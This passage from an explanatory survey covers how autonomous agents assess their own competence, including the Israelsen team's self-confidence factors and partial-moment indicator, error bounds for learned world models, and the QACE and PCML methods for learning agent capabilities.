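| Solver quality | Are the shortcuts in the planning algorithm good enough for this task? | Rises if the algorithm simulates more possible futures |
| Model quality | Does the model match the real world? | Rises if the model divides time and roads more finely |
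| Alignment with user intent | Did the agent translate the user's wishes into the right task? | Falls if the dispatcher's instructions are unclear |
| Past experience | What happened on this task and similar ones? | Low on a first delivery, or after bad runs on the same roads |

Only outcome assessment and solver quality have worked-out methods for computing them. *Dave...I can assure you...that it's going to be all right* reported the same in 2017, so the other three factors have been unsolved since at least then. Of these three, model quality is closest to practical use. An agent can log its real transitions and use standard statistical tests to check whether its model could plausibly have produced them. But these tests need logs, and a truck has none before its first delivery in a new town.

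Alignment with user intent depends on whether the rewards reflect the user's preferences and whether the agent's description of the task contains everything that matters to the user. Researchers have partial methods for assessing the first, but Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique for assessing the second. Past experience is hard to formalise because useful experience can come from other tasks or other agents. For example, a second truck may have learned that the gang now waits in ambush to save fuel, a tactic missing from the first truck's model.

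The framework has no settled way to combine the five ratings. Israelsen and colleagues suggest reporting them side by side or taking the lowest. Taking the lowest makes sense if any one weakness can ruin the task, but an agent can't identify the lowest if it can compute only two of the five.

### Why the expected reward is not enough

A planning agent already computes the expected total reward of its policy, which is one measure of how well it expects to do. An expected reward above some minimum isn't enough to call the agent capable, mainly because an average doesn't measure the spread of outcomes. Suppose one delivery route always earns 10 points, while another earns 25 or loses 5 with equal probability. Both average 10, but if the dispatcher requires a total of at least 0, the second route fails half the time.

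The scale of the rewards is also arbitrary. If the designers multiply every reward by ten, the best policy stays the same but the expected total is ten times higher, so a minimum of 10 means something different. Designers often adjust rewards until the agent behaves well, and the resulting numbers may not mean anything to a user. An evaluator who instead set a minimum for every state would have to consider a vast number of states, including many the agent will never visit.

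Israelsen and colleagues therefore separate the reward that the agent uses for planning from the measure that the evaluator uses to judge the results. They call this measure a meta-utility. They want a policy that is better by the agent's own reward to also get a better rating, and they want the rating to match how people judge uncertain outcomes.

For the second requirement, Israelsen and colleagues considered cumulative prospect theory, which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman developed to describe how people judge risks. In that theory, people see outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, give losses more weight than gains of the same size, and overweight the probability of extreme outcomes. Using the theory would require estimating two curves for each user, so Israelsen's team chose a simpler measure from finance that also treats gains and losses separately.

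### The partial-moment indicator

Let z be the total reward of a run and z* the lowest total that the evaluator accepts. The upper partial moment, UPM, is the average amount by which runs exceed the standard, with runs below it counting as zero. The lower partial moment, LPM, is the average shortfall, with runs above the standard counting as zero:

UPM = average of max(z − z*, 0)

LPM = average of max(z* − z, 0)

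Their ratio R = UPM/LPM runs from 0 to infinity, and it equals 1 when gains and shortfalls balance. To get a number between −1 and 1, Israelsen and colleagues put the logarithm of the ratio through an S-shaped curve, 2/(1 + e^(−ln R)) − 1. Since e^(−ln R) is just 1/R, this simplifies to (R − 1)/(R + 1), and therefore to

indicator = (UPM − LPM)/(UPM + LPM)

They give an example with two equally likely outcomes, 25 and −5, and a standard of 0. The UPM is 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 and the LPM is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The ratio is 5, so the indicator is 10/15, or 2/3. The agent gets a fairly high rating even though it is as likely to miss the standard as to meet it, because its gains are five times as large as its losses.

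UPM − LPM is the average reward minus the standard, and UPM + LPM is the average distance of a run's reward from the standard in either direction. The indicator is the first divided by the second, so its sign depends only on whether the average reward is above or below the standard. Israelsen and colleagues found the average reward inadequate on its own, but dividing by UPM + LPM adds information about the spread and removes the arbitrary scale of the rewards.

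It also breaks their first requirement in some cases. A policy that always earns 1 point gets an indicator of 1, the maximum, while the policy with outcomes of 25 and −5 gets 2/3. An agent that maximises expected reward will choose the second policy, which averages 10 points, and so lower its own rating. A dispatcher who mainly wants the truck to meet the standard every time may well prefer the first policy, which has the higher rating.

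Israelsen and colleagues concede that very different distributions can have the same indicator. The first row below is their case, and the other two are constructed to match it.

| Outcomes, with a standard of 0 | Chance of meeting the standard | Average reward | Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (50%) or −5 (50%) | 50% | 10 | 2/3 |
| 1 (99%) or −19.8 (1%) | 99% | 0.79 | 2/3 |
| 95 (5%) or −1 (95%) | 5% | 3.8 | 2/3 |

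A user who sees only the number can't tell an agent that nearly always succeeds from one that nearly always fails. One remedy is to also report the chance of meeting the standard. When success and failure are all that matter, Israelsen and colleagues recommend using the odds of success in place of the ratio of partial moments. Another remedy is to square the gains and shortfalls before averaging, which gives the three rows in the table different values. But an even bet on winning or losing 1 point and an even bet on winning or losing 25 would still both have an indicator of 0.

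The most useful remedy is to recompute the indicator for a range of standards, using the simulated runs already available. Suppose the robot with a 60-second limit always finishes in 59 seconds, and another robot with the same limit always finishes in 40. Both have an indicator of 1, but with a limit of 58 seconds, the first robot's indicator drops to −1 while the second's stays at 1.

### The doughnut truck

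Israelsen and colleagues test the indicator by simulating their doughnut truck and the motorcycle gang on a road network. The truck can go straight, turn left or right, turn back, or wait. It gains 1,000 points for reaching its destination, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it, and loses 100 for each time step before it arrives. With a standard of 0 points, a delivery is acceptable if the truck arrives within ten steps without being caught.

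In one network, the truck followed the best possible policy for 10,000 simulated runs. The totals formed two clusters, one for safe deliveries and a slightly larger one for captures, and the indicator was negative. Since no other policy could have earned more on average, the low rating reflected the difficulty of the roads and starting positions rather than poor planning.

Next, they compared three networks with 1,000 runs each, keeping the rewards the same and using the best policy for each network. In the first, the truck could not reach its destination without being caught, and the indicator showed no chance of success. In the second, the truck had a better chance of escape, but it had few routes to the destination and still depended on favourable moves by the gang, so the indicator remained low. In the third, the truck had several ways to escape and to reach the destination, and the indicator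 was much higher. The indicator therefore changed in the expected direction when only the context changed.

These runs also show a problem with using total reward as the outcome. A truck that the gang catches immediately scores −1,000. A truck that evades the gang for 20 steps and then delivers the doughnuts loses 2,000 points for the time and gains 1,000 for the delivery, so it also scores −1,000. The two runs therefore count as equally bad, although most customers would prefer a late delivery to none. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that the indicator mainly measures the ability to deliver quickly, and they recommend rating several outcomes separately when more than one matters.

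Another experiment on the third, easier network used a policy that the planning algorithm had not finished computing. Every run scored below zero, and the indicator fell to −1. That value was correct for the unfinished policy, but a dispatcher might wrongly conclude that the roads were impassable when the planning algorithm only needed more time to run.

### Rating the planning algorithm

The solver-quality factor is meant to detect this problem. A solver is the algorithm that turns a model of the task into a policy. Ideally, the evaluator would compare the agent's policy with the best possible one, but an agent that could compute the best policy would use it. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2018), in *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents*, instead compare the agent's everyday solver with a "trusted" solver that may use more time and computing power.

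They compare the two solvers' distributions of total reward. Any policy that can be simulated yields such a distribution. Comparing the policies state by state would not work for every pair of solvers, because some plan for all states and others only for those the agent can soon reach.

The trusted solver is too slow to run before every task, so the designers train a neural network, called a surrogate model, to predict its results. They first run the solver on many training tasks and record the average and spread of its rewards. The network learns to predict these two numbers from features of the task. Before a new delivery, the agent simulates its own policy and compares the results with the network's prediction for the trusted solver.

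The comparison combines three quantities. The first is whether the everyday solver's average reward is higher or lower than the trusted solver's. The second is the difference between the averages as a fraction of the whole range of rewards in the training tasks, f. The third is the Hellinger distance H, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Together they give

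q = ±√f × H, with a plus sign if the everyday solver has the higher average

solver quality = 2/(1 + e^(−5q))

A score of 1 means that the solvers are equally good, a score near 0 means that the everyday solver is much worse, and a score near 2 means that it is much better. (Anyone who implements this should know that the printed formulas seem to contain slips. The 2018 paper and its successor both divide q by 5 instead of multiplying. A q of 1 would then give only 1.10, although the text describes the score as close to its limit there. The later paper also reverses the sign of the difference, which would give the worse solver the higher score.)

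The 2018 experiments used Monte Carlo tree search, a solver that simulates sequences of actions up to a chosen number of steps ahead, called its depth. The task was an earlier version of the truck problem, in which a vehicle escorts a VIP away from a pursuer. On a map with 13 intersections, the trusted solver had a depth of 9. Solvers with depths of 6 to 10 were about as good, and those with depths of 1 to 3 were much worse. On a map with 45 intersections, the trusted solver had a depth of 25. Only solvers with depths of 22 and 28 came close, and those with depths of 7 and 10 did very badly. A solver that is good enough for a small map can therefore fail on a larger one, where a rating from the small map would be misleading.

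Surprisingly, on the larger map, the solver that looked only one step ahead scored 0.83, better than those with depths from 4 to 19. These intermediate solvers probably searched far enough to detect danger and wait, losing points at each step, but not far enough to find a way through.

These first comparisons simulated both solvers directly. Later ones used the surrogate model and varied how often the vehicle moved as intended. Compared with a trusted solver of depth 8, a solver of depth 3 was slightly better when the vehicle moved as intended 25% of the time and slightly worse at 75%. A solver of depth 1 was moderately worse at 25% and much worse at 75%.

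The score also has weaknesses. It depends on the range of rewards in the training tasks, so the same two solvers can get different scores. In a constructed example, an everyday solver that was somewhat worse than the trusted one scored 0.667 when the range was 5 and 0.002 when it was 0.05. The formula summarises each distribution by its average and spread, which describes the truck's two clusters of deliveries and captures poorly. The surrogate model uses only the number of intersections and how reliably the vehicle obeys, and omits obvious influences such as the distance to the destination.

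Israelsen and colleagues later plotted the two ratings for 341 random road networks, along with the result of one delivery attempt on each. Successes were more common where both ratings were high, though a few lucky deliveries succeeded where both were low. This is encouraging, but the attempts took place in the same simulated world that produced the ratings. A mistake in the model would have affected both the ratings and the outcomes, so the result can't show whether the ratings would hold on real roads.

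### Outcomes that can only be ranked

Some outcomes have an order but no natural score. Generalized outcome assessment extends the indicator to such cases. The evaluator sorts all possible outcomes into ranked classes, numbers them from worst to best, and chooses the lowest acceptable class, z*. With P(z) as the predicted probability of class z, the ratio becomes

R = Σ (z − z* + 1) P(z) over acceptable classes / Σ (z* − z) P(z) over unacceptable classes

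The 1 added to the numerator makes an outcome in the lowest acceptable class count as a success instead of contributing nothing. The indicator is again (R − 1)/(R + 1).

For the café robot, the classes are the number of items it clears, from 0 to 3. If clearing two is good enough, the numerator is 0.134 × 1 + 0.471 × 2 = 1.076 and the denominator is 0.173 × 1 + 0.222 × 2 = 0.617, so the indicator is 0.27. If the owner requires all three items, the indicator drops to −0.42.

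The formula treats each step between neighbouring classes as equally important, so the result depends on which classes the evaluator lists. Suppose the owner adds a class for "picks up one item but drops it" between clearing none and clearing one. The robot never drops anything in this example, so the new class has zero probability. But the indicator still falls from 0.27 to 0.12, because clearing nothing is now three classes below the standard instead of two.

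A difference of this size can change the rating the user reads. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), a robot ran 100 simulations before each task and reported its confidence in words, using "fair" for any indicator from −0.25 to 0.25. On that scale, the imaginary class would lower a better-than-fair rating to fair. With only 100 simulations, chance can do the same, since the indicator has a standard error of 0.1 when equal gains and losses are equally likely.

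### Agents that learn their model

In the truck example, the designers wrote the model by hand. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, replace it with a neural network that learns from recorded runs. The network, called a world model, predicts the states that follow from a starting state and a series of actions. The agent observes the real world only once, at the start. After that, each predicted state becomes part of the input for the next prediction until the simulated task ends.

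Estimating the probability of an outcome requires a network that can generate many different futures. A network that always predicts the most likely next state can only forecast success or failure, not a probability. Acharya and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, a type of network that produces varied samples resembling its training data, and give it a memory of earlier steps. The memory matters when the current observation is incomplete. For example, working out how fast an object is moving requires its position in more than one frame.

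The agent can use the simulated runs to estimate how likely it is to reach a target within, for example, ten minutes, and how that probability changes with the starting conditions. It can assess a new policy without retraining the world model, because the model predicts the results of actions, not which actions the agent will choose.

To make the model independent of any task, Acharya and colleagues train it on runs with random actions. They argue that this explores the environment thoroughly, but random actions may rarely reach the states that a skilled policy visits. In CartPole, one of their two test environments, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Random pushes soon let the pole fall, so the training data would contain few long balancing runs, the kind a skilled agent most needs to predict. An agent that learns a policy directly, without a model of the world, cannot simulate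 its future at all.

### Small errors over many steps

A model that is nearly right at each step can be badly wrong about a whole task. Total variation measures the error at one step as the largest difference between any event's probability under the model and its true probability. Suppose this difference is at most 1% for every state and action, and a task takes 50 steps.

Each simulated run can be paired with a real run from the same starting state. If the model's error is at most 1% per step, the runs can be matched so that they reach the same next state at least 99% of the time. As long as the two runs agree, the policy picks the same action in both, so they again have at least a 99% chance of agreeing at the next step. The chance that they agree for all 50 steps is therefore at least 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605. Success or failure can differ only in the remaining pairs, so the predicted chance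 of success can be wrong by at most 0.395.

The prediction error can be that large. If the truck has a 1% chance of breaking down at each step, and the model omits breakdowns but is otherwise perfect, a policy with a predicted success rate of 100% will succeed only 60.5% of the time. Other model errors of the same size, such as an error about which lane the truck will use on an empty road, don't affect the delivery. The bound is therefore a maximum, and the actual prediction error is often much smaller.

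The number of steps matters as much as the accuracy of each one. With an error of 0.1% per step, the limit for 50 steps is about 0.05, but with an error of 1% and 200 steps, it is 0.87, which guarantees almost nothing. Even a 1% error is hard to achieve for a model that learns from experience. To estimate a 70% chance with an average error of one percentage point, an agent needs about 1,300 tries of the same action in the same state, and a realistic task has many states.

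### Why the chosen policy looks too good

Planning adds a second error because the agent chooses the policy that looks best in its model. Suppose the truck can take any of ten routes, each with a true success rate of 80%. The model's estimate for each route has an independent random error with a standard deviation of five percentage points, and is as likely to be too high as too low. The truck picks the route with the highest estimate. On average, that estimate will be about 88%, but the route will succeed only 80% of the time. With 100 routes, the average highest estimate rises to nearly 93%.

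Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but choosing the highest favours those with upward errors. Similarly, the worst of ten test conditions, picked out after seeing the results, tends to look worse than it is. If some routes are better than others, the truck gains by comparing them, but the estimate for the one it picks will still tend to be too high. Routes that share roads also share errors, which weakens the effect. But a planning algorithm may compare millions of policies, and it can find one that depends on a flaw in the model, such as letting the truck through a gap between two buildings that is too narrow for a real one.

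Running more simulations of the chosen policy helps only if the errors came from running too few, because new runs will repeat any errors that came from the model.

### Independent checks on the prediction

Held-out validation avoids this by using one set of data to choose a policy and another to assess it. The designers can divide the recorded runs in half and train a separate model on each half. The agent plans with the first model and simulates the chosen policy in the second. In the example with ten routes, the second model's estimate would average 80%, because its errors did not influence the choice. However, each model has only half the data. Both will also share any error caused by how the data were collected, so two models trained on summer deliveries may both be wrong about ice.

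Real runs of the chosen policy don't have that weakness, provided they take place in the right conditions. If the true success rate is 80%, the rate measured over 50 runs has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, so the runs could cast doubt on a prediction of 88% but probably not refute it. Another option is conformal prediction, which corrects new predictions by how far earlier ones missed. Israelsen and colleagues cite Guyer and Dietterich, who use it to estimate the probability that an agent's total reward will fall within a range the user chooses.

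An ensemble, a group of models trained separately for the same purpose, can show how much of the uncertainty comes from ignorance. If five models all predict a 70% chance of success, they agree about the odds, and the remaining uncertainty is randomness in the task. If they instead predict 95%, 90%, 60%, 55% and 50%, the average is still 70%, but their disagreement shows that the agent's estimate of the odds is itself uncertain. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Competency Assessment of Autonomous Agents*, use an ensemble of world models to separate these two kinds of uncertainty in forecasts of whole tasks, and describe their methods as preliminary.

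An agent can also compare its predictions with what happens once it starts and reassess its chances after a surprise, as in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023). A more cautious agent would not rely on its model in situations where the model is untrustworthy. *DreamLedger* (2026) is about deciding which situations those are.

Disagreement among the models in an ensemble is useful evidence that their predictions are unreliable, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are reliable. Five models trained only on data from a bright café may all predict a 90% chance of success in a dim one, because that data includes no camera failures in poor light. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own framework, since an agent can detect only the kinds of problem its designers built it to look for.

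## Learning when known commands work and what they do

An agent with a model of the world can forecast its own results, but the person who buys it usually can't see that model. The buyer may have only a list of commands, such as "pick item", with no account of when they work or what they change. Verma and colleagues developed Query-based Autonomous Capability Estimation (QACE) to provide this account for the café robot and similar agents. An outside assessor has the agent carry out carefully chosen tests and uses the results to write a readable description of each command.

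QACE developed from a method for agents whose commands always have the same result. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2019) tested that method on ten standard planning problems in *Asking the Right Questions*. Even two commands and five true-or-false facts allow about 280 million different models, but the method needed only 17 queries for the smallest problem and 535 for the largest. Without randomness, a test gives the same result every time, so one run is enough. Verma's *Sample Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Taskable AI Systems* presents QACE as the extension of this method to random outcomes, alongside tools for reassessing an agent that has changed and for discovering capabilities nobody has listed.

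### What the assessor starts with

QACE needs three inputs:

- the names of the commands, with blanks for the objects they apply to, as in "pick item (location, item)"
- a vocabulary of predicates, which are true-or-false statements such as "the robot is at (location)", each with a small program that checks whether it is true
- a simulator in which the agent can carry out commands, unless real trials are safe

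The café robot's vocabulary has five predicates: the robot is at a location, an item is at a location, the robot is holding an item, the arm is empty, and the battery has charge. The checking programs, called evaluators, work out which of these are true from the simulator's coordinates and angles, a translation known as abstraction. The agent doesn't need to understand the user's vocabulary.

### A readable description of a command

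Verma and colleagues write their descriptions in the Probabilistic Planning Domain Definition Language, a standard notation for planning problems with random outcomes. Each command has a precondition, which lists everything that must hold before the command can run, and a set of possible effects with probabilities. Exactly one effect occurs each time the command runs. With the café robot's usual odds, the true description of "pick item (location, item)" is:

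| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Precondition | The arm is empty, the battery has charge, the robot is at the location, and the item is at the location |
| Effect with probability 0.7 | The robot is holding the item, the arm is no longer empty, and the item is no longer at the location |
| Effect with probability 0.2 | The battery no longer has charge |
| Effect with probability 0.1 | Nothing changes |

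Anything that an effect doesn't mention stays the same. Because the description has blanks for the item and location, it covers all of them, so tests with a can at one table also apply to a bowl on the counter. This greatly reduces the testing needed but assumes that cans and bowls are equally easy to pick up. If they aren't, the learned probability will be a blend of the probabilities for each, unless someone adds a predicate to distinguish them.

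A command can fail because its precondition is unmet or because its effect is unlucky. With a flat battery, the robot can't run the command at all. When the outcome is "nothing changes", the robot has run the command without success. The agent's response has to let the assessor distinguish these cases, because only a refusal is evidence of an unmet precondition.

### Finding a test that separates two models

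QACE starts with empty descriptions and fills them in one place at a time. A predicate can appear in two places in a command's description, the precondition and the effects. The precondition may require the predicate to be true, require it to be false, or not depend on it. The effects may make it true, make it false, or leave it unchanged. For each place, the assessor therefore forms three candidate models that differ only there.

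"Pick item" and "place item" can each involve five statements about their own location and item, and "move" can involve four. These 14 statements have two places each, or 28 in total. With three options at each place, there are about 23 trillion combinations, even if every command has only one outcome. Settling each place separately requires only 28 choices among three options, so the number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of predicates times the number of commands.

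To choose between two candidates, the assessor needs a distinguishing query, which is a test for which the candidates predict incompatible results. Any policy made up of the agent's commands could be a test, so there are far too many to try one by one. QACE turns the search into a planning problem with two copies of the world, one for each candidate. Every command acts on both copies, and each copy changes as its candidate describes. The goal is to reach a point where the copies differ, either because a command can be run in only one of them or because a statement becomes true in one and false in the other. An existing planning program can then search for a policy that reaches this goal.

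At this stage QACE ignores probabilities and considers only which outcomes are possible, an approach known as fully observable non-deterministic planning. The resulting query is a policy rather than a fixed sequence of commands, since the next command may depend on the outcome of the last one. Because the two candidates differ only in how they describe one command, the query always ends with that command.

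Verma and colleagues argue that some policy is certain to reach the difference, whatever happens on the way. For the café robot, whether this is true depends on where the test starts. The robot can't try "place item" until it is holding something, and if it has to pick the item up first, its battery may go flat. No policy can rule that out, but starting the test with a can already in the gripper avoids the problem.

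The agent runs the policy several times (five in the experiments), and the assessor discards the candidate whose prediction was wrong. If the agent refuses a command and can't complete the policy, the result may not show which candidate is wrong, and the assessor has to try another starting state. In the worst case, the time needed to find a suitable one grows exponentially. QACE shortens the search by exploring with commands it has already learned, which it runs only where their preconditions hold, and by keeping a pool of useful starting states.

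The second phase needs no new tests. For each command, QACE estimates the probability of each effect by dividing the number of times it occurred by the number of times the command ran.

### One elimination by hand

Suppose the assessor wants to know whether "the battery has charge" belongs in the precondition of "pick item". The battery might have to be charged, it might have to be flat, or its charge might not matter. The assessor has already found a state in which the command runs: the robot is at table 4, its arm is empty, its battery is charged, and a can is on the table.

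The first query compares the candidates "must have charge" and "must be flat". The assessor starts the robot with charge and tells it to pick up the can. The robot should run the command if the first candidate is correct and refuse it if the second is. It runs the command, so the assessor discards "must be flat". Even an unsuccessful attempt to pick up the can shows that the command could run.

The next query compares "must have charge" with "doesn't matter". The assessor needs the same state but with a flat battery, so the planning program searches for a way to reach it. In that state, the robot does not run the command. "Doesn't matter" predicted that it would, so only "must have charge" is left. This conclusion is safe because only the battery changed. If the arm had also been full, either condition could have stopped the command from running.

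The assessor must run a command repeatedly to learn its effects, because a possible effect may not occur every time. To find out whether "pick item" can flatten the battery, the assessor starts with a charged one and checks whether it goes flat. The chance of missing this effect in five runs is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. QACE reduces this risk by also learning effects from the runs of other queries. At least ten queries test "pick item", one for each of its five statements in each of the two places, so five runs per query give at least 50 observations. The chance that none of them shows a flat battery is about one in 70,000.

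### What the two theorems guarantee

Verma and colleagues call a learned model sound if every transition it allows is possible for the agent, and complete if it allows every transition that is possible for the agent. Neither property concerns the probabilities, so a model that wrongly gave "pick item" a 1% chance of success could still be sound and complete. A correct model is sound and complete and also has the right probabilities.

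The first theorem covers the model before QACE adds probabilities. It assumes that some set of predicates is enough to describe the agent's true behaviour. If the assessor's vocabulary contains only predicates from this set, the learned model is sound. If the vocabulary contains the whole set, the model is also complete.

Soundness is a weaker assurance when the vocabulary is incomplete. Suppose the vocabulary lacks "the battery has charge". The learned precondition could then list the other three requirements correctly and still let a user send out a robot with a flat battery. The learned probabilities would also mislead the user, because a flat battery would look like "nothing changes", which would appear to happen 30% of the time. According to those probabilities, a robot that can retry after every such outcome should eventually succeed with certainty, but the real robot's chance of success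 is 0.78.

The theorem also gives no minimum number of runs, although its proof assumes that each effect appears in the tests. That assumption is reasonable for an effect with a probability of 0.2. But if one pick-up in a hundred knocks over a glass, there is about a 60% chance that 50 observed pick-ups will include no such accident. The learned description would then omit the accident, even if the vocabulary had a predicate for broken glasses.

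The second theorem covers the probabilities. The learned model becomes correct as the number of runs per query grows without limit, provided that the first phase has produced a sound and complete model, the vocabulary is sufficient, and the effects are identifiable. Effects are identifiable if there is at least one state in which the assessor can tell from the result which of them occurred. A state where the glass is already broken doesn't qualify, because breaking it looks the same as changing nothing. The proof uses only runs from states where the assessor can tell the effects apart, so an assessor who pools all the runs could underestimate how often the robot breaks things.

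Any real assessment has a limited number of runs. Five observations of an effect with a true probability of 0.7 give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.2, which is too large for most purposes. Pooling 50 observations reduces the standard error to about 0.065. Reducing it to 0.02 would require about 525 observations, or roughly 53 runs for each of the ten queries.

An estimation error of ordinary size can greatly change the estimated chance of completing a whole task. Suppose that in 50 pick-up attempts the robot gets the item 38 times, drains its battery 7 times, and changes nothing 5 times. The estimated probabilities are 0.76, 0.14 and 0.10, and the success rate is off by less than one standard error. If the robot retries whenever nothing changes, its estimated chance of eventually picking up an item is 0.76/0.90, or 0.84, and its estimated chance of clearing three items is 0.60.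 The true chance of clearing all three is 0.47. A user who had the learned description but not the counts would have no reason to doubt the estimate of 0.60.

Learning theory can provide guarantees for limited data in simpler settings. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (2021) presents a method for learning models of commands without randomness, and the learned models never produce an invalid plan. The number of recorded runs needed to solve a given problem with high probability grows linearly with the potential size of the model. The paper leaves random outcomes to future work. Juba and Stern address these in work cited by Verma and colleagues, which gives a range for each probability but assumes that the parts of an effect occur independently. Picking up a can breaks this assumption because the arm becomes occupied, the can leaves the table, and the robot holds the can all at once.

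### Measuring the error in a learned description

Verma and colleagues use variational distance to compare a learned model with the agent's true behaviour. They generate test transitions from that behaviour, each consisting of a state, a command and the state that followed. The variational distance is the average absolute difference, over these transitions, between the next state's true probability and its probability in the learned model. A distance of zero means that the probabilities match on every test transition.

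In the example with 38 successes, the learned probability is off by 0.06 for both a successful pick-up and a flat battery, and is exact for "nothing changes". The first two outcomes make up 90% of test transitions for this command, so the distance is 0.9 × 0.06, or 0.054. It would be smaller if the test also included moves that always work. The distance can therefore look negligible even when the forecast for a three-item table is 13 percentage points too high. Verma and colleagues report distances of approximately zero for all five agents they tested, which is good evidence about single commands but weaker evidence about long tasks.

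### The comparison with GLIB

The closest existing method was goal-literal babbling, or GLIB (Chitnis, Silver and colleagues, 2020), in which an agent explores by setting itself random goals. The agent chooses something it has never achieved, such as holding a blue block, and plans for it with its current model. If the plan fails, perhaps because another block was in the way, the agent has found a mistake in its model and can correct it. GLIB-G sets goals about particular objects, while GLIB-L sets general ones, such as holding any object.

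Under certain conditions, GLIB's model also converges to the true one with probability 1. In practice, the two methods differ in how quickly they learn. GLIB discovers mistakes by pursuing randomly chosen goals, whereas QACE designs each test to settle a particular question.

Verma and colleagues tested QACE on five simulated agents. They compared it with GLIB on all but the café robot, whose planning software didn't work with GLIB. Each method learned from a single problem with at most seven objects and was then tested on problems with more objects. The time limit was four hours, and each method had 30 runs per agent.

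| Agent | Predicates | Commands | Which method learned faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café robot | 5 | 4 | No comparison |
| Warehouse robot | 8 | 4 | GLIB, marginally |
| Driving agent | 4 | 2 | QACE |
| First-responder robot | 13 | 10 | QACE |
| Elevator controller | 12 | 10 | QACE |

QACE needed at most 4% as many samples as GLIB-G to match the accuracy at which GLIB-G stopped improving. When GLIB-G learned a wrong model, it often generated the same plan repeatedly and had difficulty correcting the mistake. GLIB-L spent so long choosing goals for the more complex agents that it ran out of time after a few samples. For those agents, QACE's models were also more accurate on the larger test problems.

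The warehouse robot stacks and moves boxes that may be destroyed when it handles them. Verma and colleagues attribute GLIB's small advantage there to the robot having only two commands, one of which has no randomness, but they list four commands for this robot. Their explanation fits the driving agent better, which has one command for moving, which can cause a flat tyre, and one for changing the tyre, which always works. The reason for the warehouse result is unclear.

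Verma and colleagues also needed a different measure of error for this comparison. GLIB can learn several rules for the same command, each with its own conditions, so they could not calculate its variational distance in the usual way. They sampled 3,500 test transitions, had each learned model randomly generate a next state, and counted how often that state differed from the real one.

Even a perfect model gets a poor score on this measure. Two independent pick-ups have different outcomes 46% of the time, so the true description of "pick item" would have an error of 0.46. A model that always predicts a successful pick-up would be wrong only 30% of the time and would score better, even though it omits the flat battery. Overconfident models can therefore score better than accurate ones. This probably doesn't explain a 25-fold difference in samples, but it is a reason to give little weight to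 the narrow result for the warehouse robot.

Feng, Kumar and colleagues (2025) found in *Guided Exploration for Efficient Relational Model Learning* that GLIB's performance fell substantially with even modest increases in complexity. They built a simulated kitchen without randomness, in which an agent may have up to 2,523 possible actions and need more than 26 steps to bake two soufflés. Learning improved greatly when they gave the agent demonstrations of what each action could do and then directed it to situations that would expose errors in the preconditions it had learned.

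This is evidence for QACE's basic idea of aiming tests at specific uncertainties. However, Feng and colleagues chose those situations using an oracle that had access to the true model, which a real assessor doesn't have. Their kitchen also has 19 kinds of action, almost twice as many as the largest agents in the QACE experiments, so it is unclear how well QACE would work at that scale.

### Where the method applies

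QACE assumes full observability, meaning that the assessor can check every predicate in every state. This is easy in a simulator, which stores the position of every object. In a real café, a camera image may not show whether the gripper is holding a can or has closed beside it, and QACE would record each resulting mistake in its description as a property of the robot. Verma names partly observable settings as a future extension.

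The world must also be static, so that nothing changes unless the agent acts. If a waiter takes a can from the table while the robot is reaching for it, the assessor will record the can's disappearance as a possible effect of "pick item". An assessor could keep the waiters away during the tests, but the resulting description would leave out a common reason for failure in a busy café.

Using a simulator brings the same risk as using an agent's own forecasts. When Verma and colleagues presented the earlier method, they warned that its results are correct only for the simulated agent and inherit any errors in the simulator. Testing on the real robot would avoid those errors, but a query may involve deliberately running a command in an unfamiliar state to see what happens. They leave open the question of when this is safe outside a simulator.

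Finally, people have to supply both the vocabulary and the list of commands. QACE can find that a predicate is irrelevant to a command, but it can't add a predicate that the designers forgot. It also describes only the listed commands, although an agent that can plan may be able to combine them to do things that no single command does.

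## Discovering abilities that nobody has listed

A list of commands can be a poor guide to what an agent can do. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) illustrates this with a game based on The Legend of Zelda. The agent controls the hero, Link, who must defeat the monster Ganon and use a key to escape through a door. Its only commands are keystrokes, which are the same for a good player and a bad one. An update to the agent's planning algorithm could give it the ability to defeat Ganon, or take that ability away, without changing any command.

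The method finds such abilities by giving the agent random tasks and translating the states it passes through into the user's vocabulary. Each change from one described state to the next becomes a candidate capability. The assessor then works out when each candidate is available by placing the agent in one state and asking it to reach another. In the Ganon example, the assessor learns roughly that if Link is next to a living monster, he can reach a state in which the monster is defeated and its cell is empty.

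This method assumes that the same action always has the same result. Under that assumption, as the number of recorded runs grows without limit, the method will with probability 1 find every capability that the vocabulary can express. This holds if each capability has some chance of appearing in the random tasks and the agent can move freely between detailed states that share a description.

*Learning AI-System Capabilities under Stochasticity* (Verma, Karia and colleagues, 2023) extended discovery to random outcomes. *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025) introduced Probabilistic Capability Model Learning (PCML) for agents that accept goals, including agents built on language and vision models. Like QACE, PCML needs a simulator and a vocabulary of true-or-false statements, but nobody has to supply the names of the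 agent's commands.

### Intents and capabilities

An intent is a change that someone could ask the agent to bring about, stated in the user's vocabulary, such as "the bedroom becomes clean". A capability describes what happens when the agent pursues an intent. It consists of rules, each with a condition on the starting state and a set of possible effects with their probabilities. The effects might include changes nobody asked for, and they might not include the intended change.

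Bramblett and colleagues use room cleaning to illustrate the idea. In a simple version with invented numbers, the vocabulary has three statements: the vacuum has charge, the bedroom door is open, and the bedroom is clean. If the bedroom is dirty and someone asks the robot to clean it, the true rules could be:

| Starting state | Possible effects |
|---|---|
| Vacuum charged, door open | The bedroom is clean (80%), or the vacuum is flat and the bedroom still dirty (20%) |
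| Vacuum charged, door closed | The bedroom is clean and the door is open (90%), or nothing changes (10%) |
| Vacuum flat, door open or closed | The vacuum is charged and the bedroom still dirty (100%) |

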